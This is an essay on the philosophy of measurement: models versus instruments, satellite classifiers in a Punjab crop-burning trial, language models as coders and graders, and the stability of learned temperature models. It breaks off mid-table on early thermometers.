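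The two kinds of improvement can also depend on each other. In one ATLAS measurement, physicists fitted a separate correction for jets from bottom quarks. This cut the uncertainty from modelling those jets to 0.08 GeV, but it added a statistical uncertainty of 0.67 GeV, which more collisions would reduce.

### Physical access and cognitive access

Boge proposes that a measuring instrument uses a physical correlation to turn a property of the measured system into a number, and that a model lets people draw conclusions from that number. He writes that instruments give physical access to the world and models give cognitive access, and that a credible measurement result needs both.

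This could make models sound like mere rules for getting from data to results. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to such a view of theories in 1961, partly because scientists don't talk about theories that way. Boge agrees that the view is incomplete, and adds that models provide understanding. He draws on the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom, who defended cognitive instrumentalism in 2019. Rowbottom holds that science progresses through what it lets people understand about observable things and do with them, and that it can progress without discovering new truths about unobservable ones.

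Boge doesn't adopt the whole position, because he finds its emphasis on observable things problematic. He quotes the philosopher Alexander Bird's objection that in many experiments a scientist perceives only a computer screen, but the aim of science can't be to predict what people will see on screens. Boge is more interested in Rowbottom's view of understanding, which builds on work by Stephen Grimm. Grimm distinguishes subjective understanding, the satisfaction of having grasped a model that makes sense of things, from objective understanding, which also requires the model to be accurate. Rowbottom and Boge want something in between, where the model need not be accurate but the satisfaction must be legitimate. Boge suggests that the control people gain over phenomena makes it legitimate. The ideal gas law, though inaccurate, gives engineers such control. A model built around the zodiac may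 satisfy an astrologer, but its predictions fail when tested.

PYTHIA and HERWIG fit this account well, although Boge does not apply it to them. PYTHIA's strings and HERWIG's clusters are different pictures of the same process, and physicists do not have to decide which is right to make a measurement. They can run both programs and treat the difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

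Boge's account has more trouble with the mass itself. On his account, a model only has to get the connections between observed things right, and nobody observes a top quark. If a simulation only has to be right about jets and electrons, it is unclear why 172.52 GeV is the mass of a particle and not just the best setting for a program. Boge accepts part of this consequence. He doesn't claim that elementary particles are simply there for well-adjusted devices to discover, and he thinks people's idea of what they are measuring can change drastically with their models. But a physicist who wants to know the quark's pole mass needs the simulation to be right about more than Boge requires, because someone has to establish how the setting relates to that mass.

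Boge illustrates how models and instruments depend on each other with an experiment that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley carried out in 1887. Physicists at the time thought of light as a wave in a medium called the ether, through which the Earth was moving. The apparatus split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles and brought them together again to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. With paths of L = 11 metres, light of wavelength λ = 550 nanometres and the Earth's orbital speed of v = 30 kilometres per second, a quarter turn of the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by

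2Lv²/(λc²) ≈ 0.4

of a fringe, where c is the speed of light. Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of that.

Michelson and Morley had used the model of the ether to work out what to look for and what a shift in the interference fringes would measure. Their result in turn helped to persuade physicists that there was no ether. One could repeat the experiment today with the same apparatus and actions, but nobody would describe it as measuring the Earth's speed through the ether. Boge thinks people lose sight of such changes if they treat models and instruments as the same kind of thing. He also denies that the mutual dependence is a vicious circle, because each stage of knowledge can build on the previous one and improve it, which the philosopher Hasok Chang calls epistemic iteration.

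Boge also argues that models and instruments cannot be equated because they depend on each other. But mutual dependence does not show, as he needs it to, that models are not instruments. A mercury barometer needs a correction for temperature, and someone who calibrates a thermometer in boiling water needs to know the air pressure, yet both are measuring instruments. The ether example shows that the apparatus and its interpretation can change separately, but the case against calling models instruments has to rest on the causal connection with the target.

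### A thermometer that calculates its reading

Boge also has to specify where the instrument ends. For the drift chamber, he placed that boundary at the untransformed digital signal, before any computer had processed it.

Consider what this implies for an ordinary digital thermometer. Many of them contain a thermistor, a component whose electrical resistance R falls as it gets warmer. A chip converts the resistance into a temperature T, in kelvins, with a formula such as

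1/T = 1/T₀ + (1/B) · ln(R/R₀)

Suppose the thermistor has a resistance R₀ of 10,000 ohms at T₀ = 298.15 K (25 °C) and a constant B of 3,950 K. At 12,000 ohms, the formula gives 294.10 K, and the display shows 21.0 °C. By Boge's criterion, the indication is a digital signal inside the case, which the user never sees. The displayed temperature is a conclusion, although nobody present inferred it. Boge denies that computers draw inferences, so he would have to credit this one to the engineers who programmed the chip or to the user who relies on it.

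Accepting this would mean treating the device as a measuring instrument plus a small calculator. That fits poorly with an example Boge gives elsewhere of an instrument's state, a digital display with a numerical readout, since many such displays show the result of a calculation. The strict criterion also treats the digital thermometer differently from the one on the wall for no good reason. The maker of the wall thermometer had to know how far alcohol expands per degree to space the marks on the scale, and those marks convert a physical change into a temperature, as the chip's formula does.

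Another of Boge's criteria handles the thermistor case better. It distinguishes models of how an instrument reacts from models of the target alone. The thermistor formula describes the thermistor and contains no information about the weather or the room, so it belongs to calibration, and 21.0 can count as an indication. Applied to the top quark, this criterion divides the simulation in two. The part that describes how the detector responds to a jet would belong with the instrument, and the part that describes how a quark becomes a jet would not. This division seems reasonable, but it differs from the one Boge's strict criterion makes.

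### A network that receives a signal from its target

Boge does not apply his argument in *Models* to trained neural networks, and the reasoning that follows is not his.

Boge excludes simulations as measuring instruments mainly because the target can't cause anything unexpected in them. A simulation of top quark decays gives the same distribution, apart from random variation, whatever happens in the collider. This reason doesn't apply to a network that labels satellite photographs, because the network receives a new photograph for each field. If a farmer burns the field, the photograph changes, and the output can change with it. A surprising output may therefore come from the field, though it may also come from a fault in the program. The network differs from the top quark simulation because it receives a signal from its target, not because it was trained. A simulation that corrects a thermometer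 reading also receives something from its target.

His distinction between physical action and inference does apply here. The camera on the satellite receives light from the field, while the network only performs arithmetic on the recorded pixels, which could be ten years old. By the strict criterion, the pixels are the indication and the network is an aid to inference. *Are the AI models used in science really models?* instead treats the network's output as the indication, because researchers still need a model to get from that output to what they want to know. It cites Boge's earlier work on deep learning but does not discuss his argument against models as instruments.

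The digital thermometer gives some support to the later position. Engineers find the constant B by comparing resistances with known temperatures, much as developers find a network's parameters by comparing photographs with known answers. Both procedures produce a rule for reading a sensor's signals. Neither a thermistor chip on its own nor a network without a camera measures anything, but in both cases the sensor and rule together could be a measuring instrument.

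An instrument must also respond to the right property of the target, not just receive a signal from it. Suppose most of the training photographs of burnt fields were taken in November and most of the others in September. The network might learn to respond to long shadows. The field would still cause the output, but burning it in September would not change that output. According to Žliobaitė (2026), a learned instrument's mapping from observations to quantities should remain stable across conditions that leave the measured quantity the same. A network that responds to shadows fails this requirement because its output can change with the light over an unburnt field. Engineers can rule out most such mistakes for a thermistor because they know why its resistance depends on temperature and the formula has very few constants to check.

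In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge finds "numerous analogies" between measuring instruments and machine learning, though he doesn't conclude that networks are instruments. Even manufacturers don't fully understand how their instruments work in detail, and connecting parts from several makers adds to the uncertainty. Developers likewise adopt many algorithms because they work, without knowing why. But it is also unclear what information a trained network has extracted from the data.

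He cites a case from particle physics in which researchers partly answered the question. In 2018 Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek studied a network that sorted simulated or recorded collision data by whether they contained new or known particles. When they statistically removed the information about the masses of intermediate particles in the decays, the network failed, which indicates that it had been relying on those masses. They could run this test because they could use physical laws to calculate the masses from the data. The developers of a crop-burning classifier have no comparable formula for working out which pixels to remove.

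## Classifiers that label satellite images, texts and answers

Economists built a real version of the program that sorts photographs of fields into burnt and unburnt. It was for a trial in the Indian state of Punjab, where many farmers burn their rice stubble to clear the land in time to sow wheat. The smoke drifts as far as New Delhi. In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether payments would persuade farmers to stop. Their result depends partly on how well the program can recognise burnt fields in satellite images.

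### Why the economists could not simply visit the fields

The trial took place in autumn 2019 with 1,668 farmers. The economists randomly assigned whole villages to one of three groups, and two of the groups had variants with different sums.

| Group | Villages | Farmers | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 51 | 486 | No contract |
| Standard contract | 58 | 582 | 800 or 1,600 rupees per acre, all of it after an inspection found no burning |
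| Advance payment | 62 | 600 | 800 rupees per acre, with 25% or 50% within days of signing and the rest after the inspection |

Farmers kept the advance even if they burned their fields later. The economists hoped it would build trust and help farmers pay for other ways of removing the stubble, such as renting a baler. But it also left a smaller reward for not burning, so it could have either reduced or increased burning.

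To compare the groups, the economists had to know which farmers had burned their stubble. An inspector who visits before a farmer has cleared the stubble cannot rule out that the farmer will burn it later. Once the farmer has tilled the soil for wheat, the ash is hard to see. Inspectors therefore have only a few days to check each field, and the timing differs for each farmer.

Farmers with a contract had to phone for an inspection, and 187 of them did. Inspectors walked around and onto the plots looking for ash, charred straw and scorched weeds. The inspections gave good evidence about the farmers who called but none about the control group, who had no reason to call. Some farmers with contracts may also have left their fields unburnt without claiming the money.

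The economists also sent inspectors unannounced to about 700 plots. Ash proved that a field had burned, but a field without ash might have burned two weeks earlier or might burn the next day. Repeated visits would have caught more fires, but *Money (Not) to Burn*, a 2023 working paper by Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues, notes that the visits might also have changed the farmers' behavior.

### From pixels to a burnt field

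Satellites can photograph fields often without farmers noticing. *Detecting Crop Burning in India using Satellite Data* (Walker, Moscona and colleagues, 2022) combined images from two sources. PlanetScope, a commercial fleet of small satellites, photographed the average plot every 2.2 days at a resolution of three metres. Sentinel-2 photographed it only every 6.8 days but also recorded longer infrared wavelengths, which help to distinguish burnt from unburnt land.

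One of the most useful quantities was a char index. If B, G and R are the brightness of a pixel in blue, green and red light, it is

CI = (B + G + R) + 15 · max(|B − G|, |B − R|, |R − G|)

Charred soil is dark and close to grey, so the sum of the colours and the differences between them are both small. The index is higher for bare brown soil. It works well within about two days of a fire, then quickly loses its usefulness. The infrared signals last longer, but tilling changes them in much the same way as burning does. Of the 441 plots that inspectors knew had burned, fewer than 100 had a PlanetScope image taken within a day of the fire.

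The economists fed such quantities into a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree puts a pixel through a series of yes-or-no tests and then votes "burnt" or "unburnt". The output for a pixel is the share of trees that vote "burnt". Walker and colleagues averaged this share over the plot and classified the plot as burnt if the average exceeded a threshold. They warn that the share is not a probability.

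They had 681 training plots with labels from the ground, about 440 burnt and 240 unburnt. They tested the program by training it on 680 plots, recording its output for the one left out, and repeating this for every plot. They then tried two thresholds, one chosen to classify as many plots correctly as possible and the other to make the two kinds of error about equally frequent.

| | Highest accuracy | Balanced errors |
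|---|---|---|
| Burnt plots labelled burnt | 404 of 442 (91%) | 347 of 442 (79%) |
| Unburnt plots labelled unburnt | 151 of 239 (63%) | 182 of 239 (76%) |
| All plots labelled correctly | 82% | 78% |

A fire can change the output, but so can other things. Cloud shadows look so much like burn scars that the researchers searched the Sentinel-2 images for them and masked them by hand. The number of Sentinel-2 images was among the most important inputs, and pixels with more images were more likely to be classified as burnt. Having more clear images does give more chances of catching a scar, but lighting a fire does not change how often a satellite passes. In an early version, plot size largely determined the results. Clouds and haze also hid the fields most often when farmers were burning most, so the method worked worst then.

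### What the trial found

With the balanced threshold, the share of farmers who had burned none of their fields was 11.5 percentage points higher in the advance-payment group than in the control group. With the highest-accuracy threshold, the difference was 7.7 points. The difference between the standard-contract group and the control group was 0.8 or 2.0 points, depending on the threshold, and could easily be chance. J-PAL's *The impact of payments for ecosystem services on crop burning in India*, a summary from the research organisation that offered the contracts, gives the 7.7-point figure and reports burning by 90.1% of farmers in the control group.

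Evidence collected without the classifier supports the same conclusion. Inspectors confirmed that 18% of farmers offered an advance had burned nothing, compared with 8.5% of those offered the standard contract. In a telephone survey the following June, farmers in the advance-payment group were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they had used a baler. Farmers may misreport what they did, and a satellite may miss a fire, but there is no obvious reason both errors would produce the same difference between groups.

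The unannounced visits add less evidence. The appendix to the published *Money (Not) to Burn* reports an effect of 10.3 points from these visits, with a standard error of 7.3, which is compatible with either a large effect or none. It also reports that 37% of control plots were unburnt, far above the satellite figures, as expected when a single visit can miss a fire.

### Instrument or model

Tzvetan Moev's *Are the AI models used in science really models?* uses this trial as its main case. Moev separates a measuring step, in which economists turn images into data on burning, from an analysis step, in which they use the data to estimate the effect of the payments. In the measuring step, he treats a predicted burn scar as the indication and the burning of crop residue as the measurement outcome. A separate model connects the two, and it includes the assumption that the scar came from the farmer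 burning stubble and not from another fire. The classifier supplies only the indication, so he concludes that it is an instrument and not a model. He extends this conclusion to deep networks because other economists use them on satellite images in the same way.

The trial does not quite fit this division. Inspectors on the ground labelled the training plots as burnt or unburnt, and a plot kept the label "burnt" even if the scar had vanished before any satellite passed over. The program therefore learned to estimate burning, so its training already included the step from scar to burning that Moev assigns to a separate model.

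But his distinction can still be drawn later in the process. The program displays the average vote for a plot, and someone has to decide what follows from it. The two thresholds classify 425 plots differently, and switching from one to the other raises the estimated share of control farmers who burned nothing from 9% to 20%. Walker and colleagues describe the choice as one between "different value judgments" about how to spread the errors. It makes sense to call the average vote an indication and the share of burnt fields, with its uncertainty, the outcome. The threshold and any correction for errors then belong to the model of the measurement.

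The same trial gives some support to Emily Sullivan's rival view that networks function in science as toy models do. Walker and colleagues set out to explore whether accessible satellite images could reveal crop burning. Their classifier showed that the images could, much as Sullivan's disease-predicting network shows that diagnosis from health records is possible. Jack and colleagues then used the classifier's output to find out how much farmers had burned. Sullivan sorts models by what people use them for, and on that criterion a single classifier can be both a toy model and a measuring instrument. The trial is evidence against her view as a general account of networks in science, but it does not show that networks never function as toy models.

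The philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who asked in 2020 whether machine learning is like NMR spectroscopy, reached a conclusion similar to Moev's from a case in biology. In NMR spectroscopy, a chemist puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and records radio signals from its atomic nuclei. Working out a protein's structure from those signals takes a great deal of calculation, but the spectrometer is still considered an instrument. The comparison answers one objection to learned instruments, that they calculate too much. But the spectrometer corresponds to the satellite and the classifier together, just as a digital thermometer needs both a thermistor and a chip.

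Moev thinks the question matters because it determines what people can expect to learn from a network. Instruments generally help people analyse a system or intervene in it without explaining it, which he calls pragmatic understanding. The trial fits that description. The classifier helped to establish that advance payments reduced burning, but the economists had to ask the farmers why. According to J-PAL, in a subset of farmers with contracts, 92.2% of those offered an advance said they had trusted that the money would come, compared with 85.4% of those offered the standard contract.

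### When "prediction" means measurement

Machine learning researchers would usually say that the classifier predicts burning, although the fires are over by the time it runs. Alexander Mussgnug, whom Moev credits with first connecting the philosophy of measurement to such networks, argued in 2022 that describing such work as prediction has consequences. His example is mapping poverty in regions without recent surveys.

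In 2015 Blumenstock and colleagues trained a program on mobile phone records from Rwanda to predict wealth. The target was an index they had built from eight answers in a telephone survey. The questions covered whether a household had electricity, a refrigerator, a radio, a television, a bicycle or a motor scooter, and how many people and children lived in it. A program can predict this index well even if no one has shown that the index measures poverty. Mussgnug objects that researchers who describe their task as prediction need only check how well their predictions match the index, yet they present the result as information about poverty.

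One might hope to deal with this in two stages, by checking first that the program matches the index and then that the index matches poverty. Mussgnug replies that two good matches do not guarantee a third. A little arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that the program's output has a correlation of 0.8 with the index, and the index has a correlation of 0.8 with poverty, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation between the output and poverty could then be as low as

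0.8 × 0.8 − √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28

It could also be as high as 1 if the program happened to ignore everything in the index unrelated to poverty. Its departures from the index would then be improvements, but a test against the index would count them as errors.

Mussgnug proposes to treat the training as calibration. A watchmaker may set a watch by an atomic clock, but the owner uses it to tell the time, not to predict what the atomic clock would show. Similarly, developers would calibrate a program against a poverty index and then be responsible for how well it measures poverty. He describes the trained program as a measurement model that also functions as an instrument. Moev objects that this leaves unclear which of the two it is. The distinction matters little for validation, since someone has to compare the output with the property of interest either way.

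Moev's other example, forecasting share returns, makes the distinction clearer. A forecaster can wait a month and see the actual return. Waiting won't show how poor a Rwandan village was in 2015, so researchers can check an estimate of its poverty only against another measurement.

In the crop-burning trial, "burnt" meant any sign of burning anywhere on a plot, and a farmer with at least one burnt plot counted as having burned. This definition suits a contract that forbids all burning, but it would be a poor measure of smoke, because a farmer who stopped burning four of his five plots would still count as a burner. About 18% of the farmers had at least one plot classified as burnt and at least one classified as unburnt. Jack and colleagues did not try to detect a change in air quality, because on average fewer than ten farmers per village took part. They used another study's estimate of the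 deaths that crop burning causes to calculate the lives saved.

### How labelling errors shrink an effect

Even with the right measurand, mistakes in the labels distort the result. The sensitivity of a classifier is the share of burnt fields that it labels burnt, and its specificity is the share of unburnt fields that it labels unburnt. If the true share of burnt fields is p, the share labelled burnt is

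q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Take a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and suppose that farmers burned 40% of fields in the control group and 30% in the group with payments. The classifier gives

- control: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.38
- payments: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.31

Each figure is within two points of the truth, yet the payments appear to have reduced burning by 7 points instead of 10. Adding more fields would not help, because classification errors multiply the true difference between the groups by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here.

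Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction changes 0.38 to 0.40 and 0.31 to 0.30. It restores the size of the effect but adds no information about whether the effect exists. If the 7-point difference had a standard error of 3 points, the corrected 10-point difference has a standard error of at least 4.3, so the ratio of the difference to its standard error is no higher than before.

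The formula helps to explain why the working paper on the Indian trial gives quite different levels of burning for individual plots with the two thresholds, but similar effects. The test results imply a shrinking factor of about 0.55 for both thresholds, so both should shrink the effect about equally. Applying the correction to the shares of burnt plots gives the following.

| | Highest accuracy | Balanced errors |
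|---|---|---|
| Control, as labelled | 85.0% | 70.4% |
| Control, corrected | 88% | 85% |
| Advance payment, as labelled | 73.5% | 56.8% |
| Advance payment, corrected | 67% | 60% |
| Difference, as labelled | 11.5 points | 13.6 points |
| Difference, corrected | 21 points | 25 points |

The correction narrows the gap between the two figures for the control group from 15 points to 3, which is encouraging, but it also nearly doubles the apparent effect of the payments. The true effect may well be larger than the classifier's raw output suggests, but there is reason to doubt it is this large. Jack and colleagues found that the 10-point rise in the use of balers was enough to explain the whole reduction in burning among farmers. It would not explain a reduction of 20 points or more, unless farmers used other methods that the survey missed or stopped burning only some of their plots.

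The correction assumes that the error rates from the inspected plots hold for all the others, but inspectors did not choose those plots at random. The unburnt plots belonged to farmers who had phoned to claim a payment, and inspectors confirmed most of them during a period of about two weeks. They found many of the burnt plots on surprise visits, while the ash was still visible. Plots that burned at another time, or that farmers tilled sooner, may be harder to classify.

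The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same in every group. Suppose the payments had no effect, so that farmers burned 40% of fields in both groups, but those with a contract tilled sooner after a fire. If the sensitivity were 0.8 for the control group and 0.7 for the payment group, the classifier would label 38% and 34% of fields as burnt. Dividing by 0.7 would then increase the false effect from 4 points to nearly 6.

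In the Indian trial this assumption is hard to test, because every confirmed unburnt plot belonged to a farmer with a contract. The economists compared the classifier's outputs for other plots and found similar distributions across the groups. Walker and colleagues noticed slight differences among plots classified as unburnt, though not in the direction that worried them most. But similar outputs do not show that error rates were equal. Measuring how often the classifier mistook unburnt control fields for burnt ones would have required some control fields that were confirmed as unburnt.

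The size of the effect matters for policy because the economists divide by it to calculate the cost of each additional acre left unburnt. The advance-payment contracts cost about 310 rupees per acre on average. Dividing by an effect of 0.115 gives 2,700 rupees, and dividing by 0.077 gives 4,050. Both results use the same satellite images and payments, and differ only in the threshold.

### Language models as coders of texts

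Social scientists have long paid people to read documents and sort them into categories, a task they call coding, and language models now do some of this work. The economist Melissa Dell, whom Moev quotes, describes deep networks as tools that turn unstructured texts or images into structured data for later analysis. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing*, Medeiros (2026) lists central bank communication and company disclosures as material for language models "as measurement". He advises economists to treat each AI output as a prediction, a measurement or a simulation, because each has different statistical requirements.

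Suppose economists ask a language model to mark every central bank statement that signals higher interest rates, in order to compare two decades with 10,000 statements each. If 40% of the statements in one decade and 30% in the other really give such a signal, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 reduce the measured difference from 10 points to 7, as with the fields. The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful here, since central bankers' vocabulary changes and a model may classify recent statements more accurately than old ones.

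The economists can avoid that assumption by drawing a random sample of statements from each decade, having people code them, and calculating the average difference between the model's labels and the human ones. They then subtract that average from the model's result for the decade. In the example, the model's share is on average 2 points too low in one decade and 1 point too high in the other, and subtracting these errors gives the correct shares of 40% and 30%.

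The difficulty is that this takes many human labels. With 100 hand-coded statements per decade, the estimated difference of 10 points would have a standard error of about 5.2 points. If the economists ignored the language model and used only the 200 human labels, the standard error would be about 6.7 points. Adding nearly 20,000 machine labels therefore reduces the standard error by less than a quarter. To reduce it to 2 points, people would have to code about 750 statements per decade. With a more accurate model, they would need fewer human labels, but the economists can only learn how accurate the model is from those same labels.

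Using the earlier formula and assuming equal error rates makes a small sample more useful, but its size still limits how precise the correction can be. If people check 100 statements that give the signal and 100 that don't, the shrinking factor of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the corrected value of a measured 7-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9.3 to 10.8 points. With only 10 of each, the range is about 8 to 13 points.

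These calculations treat the human labels as correct. An inspector who finds ash has evidence of a fire that does not depend on his opinion, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a central bank's cautious sentence signals a rise in interest rates. Correcting a model against one reader's labels brings its results closer to what that reader would have said, but it does not show whether the reader understood the bank. Mussgnug wants researchers to answer that kind of question before they call the result a measurement.

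### Language models as graders

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters, but a grader must judge whether free-text answers are right. Developers often use another language model as the grader. The measurand is the share of answers that are correct. Like any other classifier, the grader has a sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and a specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

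Suppose system A answers 60% of the questions correctly and system B 50%. A grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones would give A a score of 65% and B a score of 57.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the order is right. Now suppose that B writes its wrong answers in a confident style that the grader tends to accept, so that the grader rejects only 60% of them. B's score rises to 67.5%, above A's, although B still answers fewer questions correctly.

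Someone who had estimated the grader's error rates only from A's answers would not discover this, and correcting both scores with those rates would widen B's lead. To discover it, they would have to check a random sample of answers from each system. If the true gap were 10 points, checking 100 answers from each would give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 5.5 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 3,000 checked answers per system, so for an exam of 500 questions it would be simpler to have people grade every answer.

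## Two learned thermometers that disagree

Temperature is a good test case for learned instruments because an ordinary thermometer can supply the correct answers, which are harder to get for something like the tone of a central bank's statement. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two models to infer air temperature from other sensors. Both did about equally well on the usual tests of a predictive model, but the difference between their readings varied with the temperature.

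### The experiment

The data come from a box of gas sensors that stood at road level in a polluted part of an Italian city from March 2004 to February 2005. The dataset's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Air Quality* (2016), lists 9,358 hourly averages from five metal oxide sensors, along with temperature, relative humidity and absolute humidity. According to the page, the sensors drift over time and react to gases other than the ones they are meant to detect.

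Each model used four inputs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Relative and absolute humidity | Relative and absolute humidity |
| Own inputs | Sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides | Sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide |

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the four inputs plus a constant, with weights fitted by least squares. Žliobaitė trained both models on the first 60% of the hours, skipped the next 20% and tested them on the last 20%, so that the sensors and the weather had time to change. Her code first deletes every hour with a missing value in any column, including columns that neither model uses. The remaining hours may not cover the seasons evenly.

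She found that the two models had comparable mean squared errors and probability calibration in both periods. For temperatures, good calibration means that a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time does so about 90% of the time. To test robustness, she added increasing amounts of random noise to the inputs, and both models' errors grew similarly.

Then she subtracted B's reading from A's for every test hour and plotted the difference against the true temperature. The size and direction of the difference changed systematically with the temperature, whereas random errors alone would have scattered the points around zero at every temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the outputs cannot be interpreted as measurements of temperature.

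### Measurement stability

The property that the two models lack is what Žliobaitė calls measurement stability. A learned measuring procedure is stable if all its acceptable versions give the same value for the same case, under any conditions that leave the meaning of the measured quantity unchanged. In slightly simplified notation,

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c) for all m₁, m₂ in M, all o in O and all c in C

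M is the set of acceptable versions, and O is the set of possible observations, such as one hour's sensor readings. C is the set of contexts, such as seasons or cities, in which the quantity keeps the same meaning. Each version may use a different part of the observation. ≈ allows for a change of scale, so a model that gives readings in Fahrenheit can agree with one that gives them in Celsius.

None of the three usual tests compares two models' answers for the same hour. Suppose one thermometer exaggerates every departure from 20 °C by a fifth and another understates it by a fifth. At 30 °C they read 32 and 28, and at 10 °C they read 8 and 12. Their errors are equally large at every temperature, so their mean squared errors are equal, ranges of the same width around their readings contain the true value equally often, and probability calibration does not distinguish them. But their readings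 differ by 4 degrees in both cases, with the first thermometer higher at 30 °C and lower at 10 °C.

Robustness to noise does not help either. If each input to a linear model receives independent noise with variance s², the expected squared error rises by

s² × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

where the w's are the weights. A model with weights of 3 and 1 on two sensors loses exactly as much as a model with weights of 1 and 3, though the two models interpret the same signals differently.

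The usual name for this wider problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A machine learning task is underspecified if many models can predict about equally well and still differ in their structure or later behaviour. For example, if two sensors rise and fall together throughout the training period, the data cannot determine which one a model should rely on. If the first sensor later drifts by the equivalent of 3 degrees, the predictions of a model that relies on it shift by 3 degrees, while those of a model that relies on the second do not change. Neural networks can differ even with the same inputs and data, because training starts from random numbers. The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to look for features inside networks also vary between training runs.

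Žliobaitė's description of stability as independent of the usual criteria is too strong where correct answers are available, because accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If both are within 1 degree of the true temperature, they cannot be more than 2 degrees apart. More generally, the root-mean-square disagreement between two models cannot exceed the sum of their root-mean-square errors. High accuracy therefore guarantees some stability, but only for cases like the ones in the test, not for a city without a thermometer.

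### Why hot days come out too cool

Least squares can itself produce errors that depend on the temperature. Let T be the true temperature and P the prediction. In the training data, the remaining errors T − P are uncorrelated with P, since otherwise rescaling P would have reduced them. It follows that

cov(P, T) = cov(P, P) + cov(P, T − P) = var(P)

The slope of the best straight line for P as a function of T is therefore

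cov(P, T) / var(T) = var(P) / var(T) = R²

where R² is the share of the variation in temperature that the model accounts for. Suppose R² is 0.8 and the mean temperature is 18 °C. If the relation is linear, the average reading on a day of 38 °C is

18 + 0.8 × (38 − 18) = 34 °C

The same formula gives an average reading of 2 °C for a day of −2 °C. The model shifts every reading towards the mean because this minimises its average squared error.

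A maker of thermometers would stretch the scale, dividing each departure from the mean by 0.8, so that the thermometer read 38 °C on average on the hot day. Stretching also magnifies the random errors. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the root-mean-square error rises from 2.2 to 2.5 degrees. A developer who chooses the model with the lowest error would therefore keep the compressed scale. That is sensible if the goal is the best guess for a typical hour, but bad for studying heatwaves.

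This affects how to interpret Žliobaitė's graph. If A's reading minus B's is plotted against the true temperature in the training data, the slope equals A's R² minus B's. With values of 0.90 and 0.85, which many people would call comparable, the two models would be 1 degree apart on average on a 38 °C day. The formula may not hold exactly in the later test period, and sensor drift could increase or reduce the difference. A sloping pattern alone is weak evidence that the models respond to different properties. Agreement can also mislead, because two models with an R² of 0.8 would both read about 34 °C when the true temperature was 38 °C.

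### One instrument or two

Whether A and B violate measurement stability depends on whether both belong in M, the set of acceptable versions. Žliobaitė describes this set in two ways. In one passage, M includes any variation of the procedure meant to measure the same quantity, even a different instrument, so both models belong. In another, the versions in M must follow the same stated training protocol and differ only in what the predictive tests leave open. If the protocol lists the sensors, A and B follow different protocols and don't both belong in M.

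The narrower description can make stability trivial. With fixed sensors and fixed data, least squares has a single best set of weights, unless one input is an exact linear combination of the others. Retraining model A on the same hours would therefore reproduce it exactly. The test is informative only if someone varies the sensors, the data or the training method, and justifies why that change should not matter.

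On the broader description, A and B are more like an alcohol thermometer and a mercury one. When two such thermometers disagree, people usually try to find out which is wrong. Žliobaitė holds that a failure of stability doesn't justify calling one model valid and the other invalid. That is reasonable if the two models can only be compared with each other, but this dataset also contains the true temperatures, so one could plot each model's error against the temperature and see which is more accurate on hot days. Žliobaitė accepts that temperature remains well defined throughout, and that only the rule for inferring it is unsettled. The experiment is good evidence that A and B are not interchangeable, but it gives no reason to doubt that there was a definite temperature to measure.

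The humidity readings complicate the comparison further, because absolute and relative humidity, two of the four inputs, are enough to calculate the temperature without any training or gas sensors. Absolute humidity usually means the mass of water vapour in a cubic metre of air, and relative humidity is that mass as a percentage of the maximum at the current temperature. The maximum is about 9.4 grams at 10 °C, 17.3 grams at 20 °C and 30.4 grams at 30 °C. If a cubic metre contains 8.65 grams and the relative humidity is 50%, the maximum must be 17.3 grams and the temperature 20 °C.

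Many weather instruments measure temperature and relative humidity and calculate absolute humidity from them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository does not state whether the absolute humidity in this dataset was calculated that way. If it was, the models partly recovered the temperature from a number calculated from it, and they could hardly replace the thermometer that measured it.

The maximum also rises along a curve, whereas both models are linear. At a constant relative humidity of 50%, a linear rule that is correct at 10 and 20 °C would give almost 37 °C on a 30 °C day. The gas sensors may compensate for some of this error, but A and B have different gas sensors, so part of their disagreement could come from fitting straight lines to a known curve. Someone could check this by giving both models the temperature calculated with the physical formula as an extra input. If the pattern disappeared,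 the linear form was probably the cause.

### Thermometers without a standard

Žliobaitė contrasts learned models with physical instruments such as thermometers, which measure quantities defined independently of any particular instrument. Temperature has such a definition today, but it did not when early thermometers were made, as Hasok Chang describes in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*.

Scientists first needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that even the best thermometers of the eighteenth century differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, and that in 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to deal with the problem. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but the way the water boiled also seemed to matter. The Genevan natural philosopher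 Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. He could then heat the water to 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Steam at standard pressure turned out to be a more reliable reference than boiling water.

Fixed points did not settle what happens between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives the readings of three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 °C:

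| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
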